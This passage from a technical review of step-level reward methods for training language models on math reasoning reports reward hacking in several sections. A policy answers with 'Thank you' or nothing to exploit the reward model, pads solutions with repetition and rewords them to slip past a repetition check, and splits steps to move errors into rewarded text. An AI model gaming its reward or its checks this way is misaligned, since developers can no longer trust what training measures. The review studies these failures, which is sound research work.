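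PURE replaces the sum with a minimum. If $w$ is the worst of the $n$ steps and $r_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

PURE gives every step up to the worst one the worst score, and gives later steps nothing. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by reweighting the scores so that the lowest gets almost all the weight, which lets them keep the ordinary code for summing rewards. Splitting a correct step in two can't raise the minimum score. But a valid opening gets the same negative credit as the error that follows it, so PURE doesn't solve the problem of useful steps in failed solutions counting as bad ones.

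Cheng and colleagues compared the two forms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The summed form collapsed by training step 25. By step 80, its average over five math benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the 8,000 training problems didn't prevent this. The minimum form stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and its best checkpoints did at least as well as those from training on verified answers.

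| Reward | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Verified answers for all problems | 48.3% |
| PRM only, minimum form | 49.3% |
| PRM, plus verified answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The last gain, from 48.3% to 53.3%, is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 of the five points come from AMC23, a set of 40 contest questions on which the combined reward got nine more right. The advantage is more believable because the combined reward also did better on two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and on the first of these the gains were spread over four of the five benchmarks. On one benchmark, training with either reward that used the PRM took about 30% as many steps as training with verified answers to reach the same accuracy.

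Without verified answers, reward hacking still appeared at step 270, when the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Making a solution longer can't raise its minimum score, only lower it. The PRM also scores each line from the text up to that point, so a harmless phrase scores well even if no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone, and they consider it unavoidable with a PRM of this kind.

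Verified answers don't fully prevent exploitation either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that also used verified answers, training collapsed at step 365. A few long and highly repetitive solutions had ended in correct answers and earned full outcome rewards. Within five updates the model was repeating itself everywhere. Giving zero reward to solutions that a repetition check caught didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the check couldn't detect.

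### Using the PRM only to find the first error

Every design so far treats the PRM's scores as amounts of reward. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a score of, say, 0.7 has no clear meaning, whereas anyone can check whether a PRM has found the first wrong step. They therefore use the PRM only to find that step. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), is the best current reply from those who want to reward correct steps.

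VPPO gives a correct solution a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, VPPO uses the PRM to find the first step that scores below 0.8 and gives a reward of 0.5 just before that step. Every token up to that point receives this credit, and later tokens receive none. VPPO then subtracts the group's average, as GRPO does. If the PRM finds no error in a failed solution, the solution gets no reward, which also removes the reward for stopping after a valid opening.

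Suppose valid openings make up a third of the text of failed solutions, close to the 34% of steps that Liu and colleagues measured. If every answer in a group is wrong, the average credit is 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17. The openings then get about +0.33 and everything after them gets −0.17, so the model learns from a group that would provide no training signal under plain GRPO. The average rises with the share of correct answers. Once more than 40% are correct, it exceeds 0.5 and even valid openings are penalized. For models that already follow instructions well, Liu and colleagues recommend setting any such penalty to zero.

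They also tried to show that these openings are worth keeping. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, they found eight that a model failed in all 32 attempts but could solve when it continued from the valid opening of one of those attempts. However, the comparison favors the openings because each one got 32 continuations, so a question could receive about a thousand attempts instead of 32. The model might also have solved some of the eight if it had made a thousand attempts from scratch.

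The PRM finds the step with the first error in 63.2% of failed solutions on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which experts have marked the first mistake. It stops too early in 25.0% of cases and finds no error in 4.5%. In both situations the model loses some credit, but no wrong step is rewarded. In the remaining 7.3%, the PRM places the error too late and so rewards a wrong step. That rate is low, but it was measured on a fixed set of solutions, whereas training gives the policy an incentive to produce the mistakes that the PRM overlooks.

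The policy also learned to exploit the boundary of the rewarded opening. When the whole opening was rewarded, the number of steps per solution rose steeply during training. By splitting a large step that contained a mistake, the model could move most of that step's text into the rewarded part. Liu and colleagues responded by leaving the end of each opening unrewarded, for a length equal to that of the question. This greatly reduced the splitting, but they acknowledge that they chose this cutoff because it worked best in their tests and that the method still depends on how the model marks its steps.

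With the shortened openings, VPPO, which uses the PRM to locate errors, beat GRPO on all three models tested, averaging 35.4% against 33.7%, 38.0% against 36.6%, and 44.8% against 42.9% over eight benchmarks. Training with a reward that mixed the same PRM's average score for each solution with the outcome did worse than GRPO on all three.

VPPO can still change which policy is best. An approach that solves a problem 45% of the time and otherwise goes wrong in its first line earns 0.45 on average, while one that always starts with a long valid opening and always fails earns 0.5. A failing policy can't come out ahead if some policy solves the problem every time, since that policy earns 1, but the model may be unable to reach such a policy on a hard problem.

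*VeriGate* restrains the PRM differently, by using the outcome check to gate its scores. A strict gate allows step rewards only when the final answer is correct, so a policy can't gain from fooling the PRM unless it also gets the answer right. But a failed solution then gets no reward for its valid opening, and discarding that information puts the model back in the dead zone when every answer in a group is wrong. Selective Advantage is a milder gate that doesn't penalize a valid opening for a later error, but it too provides no training signal when all the verdicts in a group are the same.

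None of these rules accounts for how much an opening helps. VPPO gives the same reward of 0.5 to a series of true but irrelevant remarks as to an opening that leaves only a line of arithmetic to do, and a strict gate gives no reward to either. To tell them apart, a developer has to estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from each.

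## Estimating progress

Developers can't directly observe a prover's chance of success from an unfinished solution, so they have to estimate it. Sampled rollouts give an estimate that is right on average, but they are noisy and take a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute use the probabilities that models assign to text, but most of these methods measure something other than the prover's chance of success.

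### Training the verifier

Setlur and colleagues train a PAV as follows:

1. They sample complete solutions, which they call seeds, from the prover.
2. They cut each seed after every step and sample further rollouts from each of these prefixes.
3. They label each prefix with the share of its rollouts that reach the correct answer.
4. They train a language model to predict this label from the text of the prefix.
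5. To score a step, they take the model's prediction after the step and subtract its prediction before it.

They labelled more than 300,000 prefixes for each base policy, with 20 rollouts per prefix, which comes to at least six million completions. They then fine-tuned Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for 20,000 updates on 32 prefixes each, or about two passes through the data. The labels can be heavily skewed, for instance if most prefixes rarely lead to a correct answer, and a verifier could then do fairly well by predicting a low value everywhere. To prevent this, they divided the prefixes into those below 0.5 and those at 0.5 or above, and sampled equally from both groups. (A side effect is that the verifier leans too far towards the rarer group when the text doesn't show which group a prefix belongs to.)

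For a prefix with label $\hat q$ and prediction $r$, the usual training loss, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) sets out, is the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\hat q \log r + (1-\hat q)\log(1-r)\right]$$

The label enters this formula linearly, so a label of 13/20 has the same effect as 13 examples labelled 1 and seven labelled 0, each with a twentieth of the weight. Noise in the labels doesn't systematically raise or lower the verifier's estimates, and if the verifier trains on many similar prefixes, the errors in their labels largely cancel.

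Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers on different mixtures of seeds and rollouts, and compared how well beam search did with each. Having more seeds and fewer rollouts per prefix worked better when the sampling budget was small, but using more of the budget for rollouts worked better when it was large. This may be because a new seed adds steps that the verifier hasn't been trained on, which presumably matters most while data are scarce. Once the seeds cover most of what the prover writes, noise in the labels may become the larger problem, and more rollouts reduce that noise.

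Setlur and colleagues also choose where to sample. Like Luo and colleagues, they spend part of the budget on failed solutions that branch off from a prefix with a high value. In each, they look for the "first pit", the first step after which the estimated value is zero. They then sample many rollouts from each prefix up to the pit. For example, if the values along a solution are 0.7, 0.6, 0 and 0, the third step is the pit, and more rollouts after it would only confirm that the value is zero. Verifiers trained on these data led to better searches than verifiers trained on random seeds, especially when there were few seeds.

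A measured value of zero doesn't prove that the prover can no longer reach a correct answer. If the prover still succeeds 5% of the time, all 20 rollouts fail with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The search may therefore place the pit at a step from which the prover can still recover.

### How many rollouts a step needs

If a prover succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, an estimate of $p$ from $n$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.5$ and $n = 20$, this is about 0.11. Estimated progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.16 if they are independent.

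Suppose a step raises the true value from 0.5 to 0.6, a useful gain for one step. With 20 rollouts from the prefix before the step and 20 from the prefix after it, the estimated gain is zero or negative nearly a third of the time. The table gives the number of rollouts per prefix at which the true gain is twice the standard error.

| Value before the step | Value after it | Standard error with 20 rollouts | Rollouts needed per prefix |
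|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 196 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 796 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 580 |

Even 196 rollouts aren't quite enough to rely on, since detecting the gain of 0.1 in four cases out of five, at the conventional 5% significance level, takes nearly 400. The last row is the most discouraging because it describes the hard questions for which step rewards are supposed to help. Doubling the chance of success on these questions is excellent progress, but 20 rollouts will usually fail to detect it. Setlur and colleagues used more than 100 rollouts per state for a toy problem where they wanted very accurate values, and even that leaves a standard error of 0.07 on a difference between values near 0.5.

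Neighbouring steps share a value estimate, so an error in it affects the measured progress of both. If the value after step 3 is estimated 0.1 too high, step 3 gets 0.1 too much progress and step 4 gets 0.1 too little. These errors cancel when progress is summed over the whole solution, but if each step is rewarded only for its own progress, step 3 still gets too much reward and step 4 too little.

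Instead of using a verifier, developers could estimate progress by running new rollouts during training. Kazemnejad and colleagues do this with the policy π as its own prover. This takes a lot of compute. Running 20 rollouts after each line of a 20-line solution adds 400 completions for every answer the policy writes, and running 200 after each line adds 4,000. But each new set of rollouts has new random errors, so the errors average out over many updates.

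A trained verifier smooths out much of this noise but adds errors of its own, which Setlur and colleagues acknowledge limit their method. These errors don't average out in the same way, because a verifier that overrates a certain kind of line does so every time the policy writes one. Subtracting one prediction from the other removes only errors that affect both equally, such as overrating every prefix of a question that looks easy. Otherwise, a verifier that is within 0.05 of the truth on every prefix can still misjudge progress by 0.1, as much as the entire gain in the example above. The verifier also learns from the prover's solutions but scores steps written by π, which may look different even before training starts.

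There is one shortcut for provers that are Best-of-K policies. Setlur and colleagues train the verifier to predict the value under π and then convert each prediction:

$$Q^{\text{Best-of-}K}(s,a) = 1 - \left(1 - Q^\pi(s,a)\right)^K$$

One verifier therefore works for every K, but the conversion magnifies errors at low values. With K = 4, a true value of 0.10 becomes 0.34, while a prediction of 0.12 becomes 0.40. The conversion also magnifies real progress by about the same factor, so the larger scores are no more reliable.

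### The probability of the known answer

Developers can avoid rollouts by measuring how likely the model is to give the reference answer if it has to answer immediately. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, short for Progressively Ascending Confidence Reward, cut off the solution after each step, append a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and compute the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer $y^*$. The score for step $a_h$ is the change in its logarithm:

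$$C_h = \log \pi(y^* \mid s_{h+1}) - \log \pi(y^* \mid s_h)$$

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), another method from 2025, applies the idea to agents that gather information with tools. As *A²TGPO* (2026) describes it, IGPO rewards each turn with the change in the answer's probability, adjusted for the answer's length, and keeps the outcome reward for the last turn. This requires one extra pass of the model over the answer per turn.

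These measures involve no sampling, so they have no sampling noise. They can also detect changes that rollouts miss. If a step raises the prover's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.01, all 40 rollouts (20 before the step and 20 after it) fail about 80% of the time. The probability a model assigns to the answer can rise measurably even at values this small.

But they estimate the success of a model that stops reasoning and answers at once. This model is in effect a prover that does no further work, so its success rate is a poor measure of steps whose benefit comes later. In an invented example, 30% of rollouts succeed before the first step, but the model would give the right answer, 12, with probability only 0.05 if it had to answer immediately.

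| Step | Rollout success after it | Progress | Probability of answering 12 now | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Guesses that the answer is 12 | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.80 | +2.77 |
| Solves the equation and gets 12 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 0.98 | +0.20 |

The guess gets nearly all of the reward, while the equation gets none. Rollouts also reward a lucky guess, since the prover tends to keep it, but they reward the equation equally. A wrong guess loses reward under either measure, so guessing gains nothing on average if the model has no information about the answer. The risk of rewarding guesses is greater on questions with few plausible answers, where a model can often guess right without a derivation.

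Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that the measure still reflects the reasoning. Steps raised the answer's probability more consistently in solutions that reached the correct answer. Among those solutions, the rise was more consistent when GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent than when it judged it flawed or irrelevant. When GPT-5 compared two steps from the same solution, it also tended to pick the one with the larger gain as more critical. In one example, the line that introduced Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients, had a log gain of 4.83, so it made the answer about 125 times as likely.

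They also prove that the average log gain is never negative for steps that the model writes when it already knows the answer. The proof rests on the identity

$$C_h = \log \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h, y^*)}{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

So a step scores well if knowing the answer would make the model much more likely to write that step. A key insight scores well, but a line that simply states the answer scores even higher. During training, the model writes its steps without knowing the answer, and the formula's average gain over those steps is zero or less.

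Suppose the answer's probability is 0.4, and the model attempts a calculation that is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1. The average probability stays at 0.4, but the log probability changes by +0.56 or −1.39, for an average of −0.41. If the step reward is the change in log probability, a model that can't predict whether its calculation will be right gets a higher average reward by restating the question, which leaves the probability unchanged and scores 0. Rewarding the change in plain probability avoids this bias because both steps then score 0 on average.

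Yoon and colleagues remove the penalties by rescaling the scores within each group to lie between 0 and 1. They found that allowing negative scores sped up learning at first but made it plateau earlier. They also use return-to-go credit, so a restatement just before a useful step is also rewarded for that step's gain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 52.6% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for outcome rewards alone. Most of that difference came from four more correct answers among the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

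*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards an agent when its belief in the right answer rises but does not penalize it when that belief falls. This avoids punishing temporary doubt, but penalties no longer offset repeated gains. If the belief goes from 0.2 to 0.5, back to 0.2 and up to 0.5 again, the agent earns 0.6 for a net gain of 0.3, so it could earn extra reward by repeatedly confusing itself and recovering.

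The probabilities can come from the policy in training or from a frozen copy of the model. If they come from the policy, the reward for the same step changes with every update. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen copy, which keeps the rewards stable and reproducible. But if the policy later learns to make use of a step, the reward for that step doesn't rise.

A sudden early rise in confidence might be a sign that the model is guessing. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) tracked models' confidence in their final answer after each step. Confidence tended to be high early on when the model took a shortcut, and to rise gradually when its reasoning was faithful. But none of the four confidence measures detected shortcuts consistently in every setting, so a developer couldn't rely on them to filter the rewards.

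*ExpRL* (2026) has a judge model compare each prefix with a reference solution, rather than using answer probabilities, and credits each step with the change in the judge's score. A bare guess won't necessarily score well, since it reproduces none of the reference solution's reasoning. However, the score measures similarity to one solution rather than a model's chance of success, so a valid alternative approach may appear to make no progress. Running the judge on every prefix also adds computation.

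### Adding confidence to the estimate

A low probability for the right answer can mean that the model is undecided or that it is sure of a wrong answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*, try to separate the two. After each step, they insert a prompt for the final answer and sample five short answers of at most ten tokens. From these they compute a confidence between 0 and 1, which is high when the model has little uncertainty about each token. They also compute the average probability of the tokens in the reference answer, which they call accuracy. The step potential combines the two:

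$$\Phi = 1.5 \cdot \text{Acc} \cdot \text{Conf} + 0.5 \cdot \text{Acc} - \text{Conf}$$

Φ is 1 if the model has full confidence in the right answer, −1 if it has full confidence in a wrong one, and near 0 if it has little confidence in any answer. Each step receives a reward based on the change in Φ, in addition to the outcome term.

This samples up to 50 tokens per step, so it takes far less compute than 20 rollouts, particularly for the reasoning models that Wu and colleagues trained, whose solutions often run to thousands of tokens. But Φ is not the probability of success, and it can fall when a step helps. Greater confidence lowers Φ whenever accuracy is below two thirds. For example, if a step raises accuracy from 0.2 to 0.3 and confidence from 0.2 to 0.6, Φ drops from −0.04 to −0.18, although the right answer has become more likely.

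The confidence term seems to matter. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 63.9% over six benchmarks, but only 62.4% without the term. Training on outcomes alone also averaged 62.4%, but with longer solutions.

Wu and colleagues checked the measure by asking a much larger model to mark where each solution first contained the complete correct reasoning and answer. Φ first exceeded 0.9 at exactly that step in 86.0% of solutions, earlier in 10.5%, and later in 3.5%. The average gap over all solutions was 3.86 steps, so where the two disagreed, they were about 28 steps apart on average. This is good evidence that a high Φ usually marks a finished solution, but it doesn't test whether smaller changes in Φ measure progress.

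Guessing would explain the early cases. A confident, correct guess takes Φ close to 1, and the method then treats all later steps as checking. To discourage needless verification, it reduces the outcome credit for later steps to 68% after one step with Φ above 0.9, and towards 50% after several. A model that guesses first and derives the answer afterwards therefore loses credit for the derivation. The method also needs answers with a fixed form, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because it computes the probability of specific tokens.

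### Ratios between two models' probabilities

Some methods score a step by the ratio of its probability under a trained model to its probability under a reference model, usually the same model before that training. They need no rollouts or reference answer to score a step. PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) trains a reward model on outcomes alone and takes its step rewards from such a ratio. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) uses pairs of existing models instead of training a reward model, and calls the resulting score the progress advantage.

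The reasoning starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For text without outside input, the best policy under this objective, $\pi^*$, multiplies the reference model's probability for each complete solution by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It follows that for a step from $s$ to $s'$,

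$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \beta \log Z(s') - \beta \log Z(s)$$

where $Z(s)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's rollouts from $s$. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model succeeds from $s$ with probability $v$, then $Z(s) = 1 - v + v\,e^{1/\beta}$.

In the ideal case, the ratio measures progress with the reference model as the prover, but on a different scale. With β = 0.1, a step that raises the reference model's success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.069, and one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.018. A null step still scores 0. Oh and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers agents whose tools and users respond unpredictably. Scoring a step requires running each model over the text once.

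The result assumes that the trained model is the best policy under the penalized objective and that the developer has the right reference model. Oh and colleagues concede that the first assumption is hard to test on published models, since outsiders rarely know how those models were trained. Some training algorithms have no explicit penalty and instead limit the size of each update. Oh and colleagues show that small enough limits keep the model close to the reference, but this does not establish that its probabilities have the required form.

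They tested the second assumption by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and using the ratio to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles. With the true reference model, this method picked a successful attempt every time. With an earlier version of the model as the reference, it did only 4.1 percentage points better than a random choice. On FrozenLake, a game in which moves sometimes go wrong, the choice of reference made little difference, and every version often failed to pick a successful attempt when there was one.

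The ratio can still be useful when the assumptions hold only roughly. Oh and colleagues had two small open models make eight attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks. Picking the attempt with the best score raised the average success rate from 33.1% to 38.8% for one model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for the other. They chose the best rule for combining token scores separately for each task, which inflates these results, but they report that a single rule for all tasks also beat the alternatives.

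Published models' training may have rewarded tone and formatting as well as correct answers, so a high ratio may reflect a habit rather than progress. If a model learned in training to open by restating the question, the ratio will be higher for restatements, whether or not they help. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It uses the same kind of ratio only to indicate which model is more likely to take a sequence of actions, and finds that the trained model's individual steps aren't consistently better than those of the model it started from.

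## Choosing the prover

Progress depends on which model finishes the solution, so a developer has to choose that model, called the prover. Neither the policy itself nor the strongest model available is usually a good choice.

### The policy as its own prover

If the prover μ is the policy π, the weight that Setlur and colleagues give each step becomes

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\pi(s,a) = (1+\alpha)\,A^\pi(s,a) + V^\pi(s)$$

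The last term is a baseline, so it doesn't affect the average update. That update is therefore the one from outcome rewards multiplied by $1+\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ only doubles the learning rate. An exact policy gradient already credits each step with its effect on the policy's own success, so rewarding that effect again adds no information.

In practice, gradients are noisy, and the extra rollouts in Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO can reduce that noise. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) found that VinePPO needed fewer updates than a variant of GRPO on a small path-finding task, although each update took about five times as long. Rewarding a policy for its own progress can therefore make learning steadier, but it doesn't change the average direction. If the policy almost never succeeds, its measured progress is close to zero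 on nearly every step.

### Provers that are too strong or too weak

A very weak prover fails both before and after a step, and a very strong prover succeeds both times, so the step's progress is near zero. The process reward is then also near zero, and training relies on the outcome reward alone. Noise also hides the small differences that remain. If a strong prover succeeds 98% of the time before a sign error and 97% after it, the step's progress is −0.01, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.05 with 20 rollouts per prefix.

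Setlur and colleagues tested whether strong provers become more useful when the reward is discounted for every step the prover needs to finish. With a discount factor of 0.9, a line that cuts the remaining steps from five to four raises the value from 0.59 to 0.66, even if the prover always succeeds. But a Gemma 9B prover with discounting still trained a 2B policy less well than a 2B prover without it. Their explanation is that a strong prover tends to ignore the partial solution and write its own from the beginning, so it needs about the same number of steps whatever the policy has written.

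### Best-of-K provers

A Best-of-K policy lets developers adjust the prover's strength without training another model. With a perfect checker, it turns a base value of $q$ into $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose the base policy chooses between two lines on a hard question, and succeeds 5% of the time after the first and 20% after the second. The last column shows the same calculation for an easier choice, between lines with base values of 0.50 and 0.80.

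| K | Value after the worse line | Value after the better line | Difference | Difference on the easier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

On the hard question, the difference is largest at about K = 9 and then shrinks, because a prover with enough attempts succeeds even after the worse line. On the easier choice, every K above 1 makes the difference smaller. With base values of 0.005 and 0.02, the best K would be about 92. No single K suits all of these questions, and a question that starts out hard becomes easier as the policy learns.

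Since $1-(1-q)^K$ rises with $q$, a Best-of-K prover always ranks the possible next steps in the same order as the base policy's own values do. This is safe, but the prover adds no information about the steps beyond what those values contain. At K = 4, it multiplies small differences in value by about 3.4 where the base policy succeeds 5% of the time and by about 0.03 where it succeeds 80% of the time, so training puts more weight on choices where the policy usually fails and adds almost nothing where it usually succeeds.

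### Learning a hidden sequence

Setlur and colleagues first compared provers on a toy problem where they could compute values almost exactly. A small neural network generates ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and receives a reward of 1 if they contain a hidden five-token sequence (3, 6, 0, 3, 5), and 0 otherwise.

The prover is a rule rather than a trained model. If the most recent tokens match the start of the hidden sequence, the rule favors the correct next token with a weight γ and treats all other tokens equally. A higher γ makes the prover stronger, and with a very high γ it completes the sequence almost every time. The network first learned to imitate samples from the rule at γ = 5, so it started out mediocre.

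Setlur and colleagues report in their ICLR 2025 paper that, with a prover at γ = 10 and α = 1, the network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 1,000 updates (350 in their preprint). With outcome rewards alone, it needed more than 10,000. Only provers with γ between about 8 and 15 helped. Weaker ones rarely completed the sequence even from a good start, and stronger ones completed it about equally often from good and bad starts, so in both cases progress was close to zero on most tokens.

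Setlur and colleagues also stopped training after 100 updates and measured Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. Pass@N grew about five times as fast with N under the combined reward as under outcome rewards alone. The network had learned to write parts of the sequence, so it was more likely to produce the whole sequence by chance.

This is good evidence that a prover of intermediate strength can speed up learning, and noisy value estimates can't explain the speedup. It is also a very favorable case, because the prover has access to the hidden sequence, while a Best-of-K prover built from a struggling language model has no such access to the answer. Whenever the network writes a correct next token, the prover's chance of finishing rises, so the reward reveals the sequence one token at a time.

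### Provers for Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues then compared provers for language models. They fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH to use as base policies. In beam search with the 2B model, they tried Best-of-K provers with K from 2 to 32. The Best-of-4 prover did best at every beam size, ahead of the weaker Best-of-2 and the stronger Best-of-32.

They also paired each base policy with provers built from all three models, with a beam of 16.

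| Base policy | Best prover in search |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 9B |
| Gemma 9B | 27B |
| Gemma 27B | 9B |

The last row is surprising because the 27B model did better with a prover built from the 9B model, which is a third of its size. Setlur and colleagues suggest that the 9B prover distinguishes between steps that make little difference to the 27B model. The published version describes all the provers in this comparison as Best-of-4 policies, but the preprint describes them as the models themselves. If the published description is right, the prover built from the 27B model may simply have been too strong.

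Setlur and colleagues chose α once for each base policy, using that policy as its own prover, and kept the same value for every other prover, which weakens these comparisons. The value was 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. A prover with smaller progress scores may need a larger α, so part of the difference between provers could come from the scale of their scores. This is less of a concern because they found that search improved over a fairly wide range of α, from about 0.2 to 0.6.

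In reinforcement learning, Setlur and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B models with provers of either size, and the 2B prover worked better for both. This prover was weaker than the 9B policy from the start. The 2B policy overtook both provers within a few updates, but the fixed verifiers trained on them continued to help. Setlur and colleagues never updated a prover during training, though they expect that doing so would increase the gains.

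I think it's unclear how much of this gain comes from having a different prover.

The 2B policy was made by fine-tuning the 2B prover on its own correct solutions. Early in training, progress measured with the prover must therefore be close to the policy's own progress, which adds nothing to an exact gradient. Some of the benefit may come from less noisy credit, as in VinePPO. Setlur and colleagues argue that using a separate prover works much better than using the policy's own progress, but they base this on the hidden-sequence experiment and a theorem.

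Another experiment also points to estimation error. For the 9B model with a Best-of-4 prover, value plus α times progress predicted the final outcome better than value alone, especially in the early steps. This couldn't happen with exact values, since the value is by definition the chance of success. The progress term presumably compensated for errors in the verifier's estimates.

### What the theorem supports

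Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it distinguishes between the base policy's steps without disagreeing with the base policy too much about which are good. Their Theorem 3.1 is meant to show that such provers speed up learning. It assumes exact values, a separate adjustable probability for every step in every state, and an update called the natural policy gradient:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\eta\left[A^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a)\right]\right)$$

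Here η is a small learning rate. For α = 1, the theorem in Setlur and colleagues states that one update raises the policy's average value by at least

$$C\eta\; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\right) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\right)\right]$$

for some positive constant C. The first term is large if the prover's progress varies a lot between the steps that the base policy might take. The second is positive if steps that help the prover tend to help the base policy too.

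The proof appears to contain a sign error. It uses the update rule to rewrite the improvement at each state, drops a term that can't be negative, and arrives at a lower bound of

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^\mu\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\left[A^\mu\right]$$

The next line of the preprint by Setlur and colleagues swaps the two terms. The swap matters because the update makes steps with high prover progress more likely, so the second average is usually larger than the first. With the correct sign, the bound is therefore usually negative and doesn't guarantee any improvement. The end of the proof also subtracts the agreement term, while the theorem adds it. The ICLR version has both problems, and the conference's page for the paper showed no correction in June 2026.

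The improvement is easy to work out directly. For small η, the update multiplies the probability of each step by about $1 + \eta\,(A^\pi + \alpha A^\mu - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[A^\mu])$. Averaging $A^\pi$ over the new probabilities gives the improvement at a state:

$$\eta\left[\operatorname{Var}_\pi(A^\pi) + \alpha \operatorname{Cov}_\pi(A^\pi, A^\mu)\right]$$

The variance of the prover's progress has no separate term. A prover has to distinguish between steps to have any covariance with the base policy, but that alone doesn't guarantee covariance.

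For example, suppose the base policy is equally likely to write either of two lines and succeeds 1% of the time after each, while the prover succeeds 90% of the time after the first and 10% after the second. The variance of the prover's progress is 0.16, so the theorem implies a sizeable improvement. But moving probability from the second line to the first does not improve the base policy, because its success rate is the same after both.

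The corrected formula also weakens two results that Setlur and colleagues derive from the theorem. They conclude that a Best-of-K prover improves the update by a factor of order $K^2$ when the base policy's values are very low. But in that range the prover's progress is about K times the base policy's, so the improvement is about $1+\alpha K$ times what outcome rewards give. Their proof that a weak prover can improve a stronger policy depends on the variance term. The corrected formula allows this, since it doesn't include the prover's success rate, but doesn't guarantee it.

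No prover can beat the policy's own exact progress over a single small update. Among updates that change the probabilities by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence (a standard way to quantify how far apart two distributions are), the one proportional to $A^\pi$ raises success most. A separate prover can therefore be justified only by noise in the estimates of progress or by its effects over many updates.

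The second possibility is worth taking seriously. In the example with two lines, a prover that favors the first line sends the policy there more often. If the policy can then learn to finish from that line, it improves later, even though the first update gained nothing. Setlur and colleagues call this exploration, and their hidden-sequence experiment supports it. A theorem about one update can't capture this later gain, so only experiments support the claims that provers should distinguish strongly between steps and that weak provers can help strong policies.

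The theorem was also supposed to help developers choose a prover by calculation, and the covariance can still partly help with this. A developer could sample several next steps from each of many prefixes, measure the progress each step makes under the policy and under the prover, and reject provers whose measurements tend to disagree with the policy's. But if the policy almost never succeeds, its progress is too small to measure, so the test fails on the problems where a good prover would be most useful.

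### Problems the policy never solves

If a policy has no chance of solving a question, its value is zero after every line it might write, because the value of the question is the average of those values and none can be negative. A Best-of-K prover built from that policy then succeeds with probability $1-(1-0)^K = 0$ everywhere, so no step makes progress. Language models rarely have a success rate of exactly zero, but a very low one has the same effect in practice. If the policy succeeds one time in a million, a Best-of-K prover would need almost 700,000 attempts to succeed half the time.

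Prakash and Buvanesh tested this case with a graph puzzle. The graph has a center with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model must use a list of connections to find the path from the center to the end of one branch. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it, and four training methods failed: outcome rewards, VinePPO, progress rewards with a Best-of-4 prover built from the same model, and a method that trains for success in at least one of N attempts. All four worked on a smaller graph with three branches of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training.

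A different model can provide the missing signal if it sometimes solves the problem. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two such provers, one trained on smaller graphs and the other on a mixture of small and large ones. These solved about 65% and 85% of the large graphs, and their Best-of-4 versions gave nonzero progress on about 50% and 60% of steps. The policy still learned nothing useful and often filled its output with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the provers were too poorly aligned with the policy.

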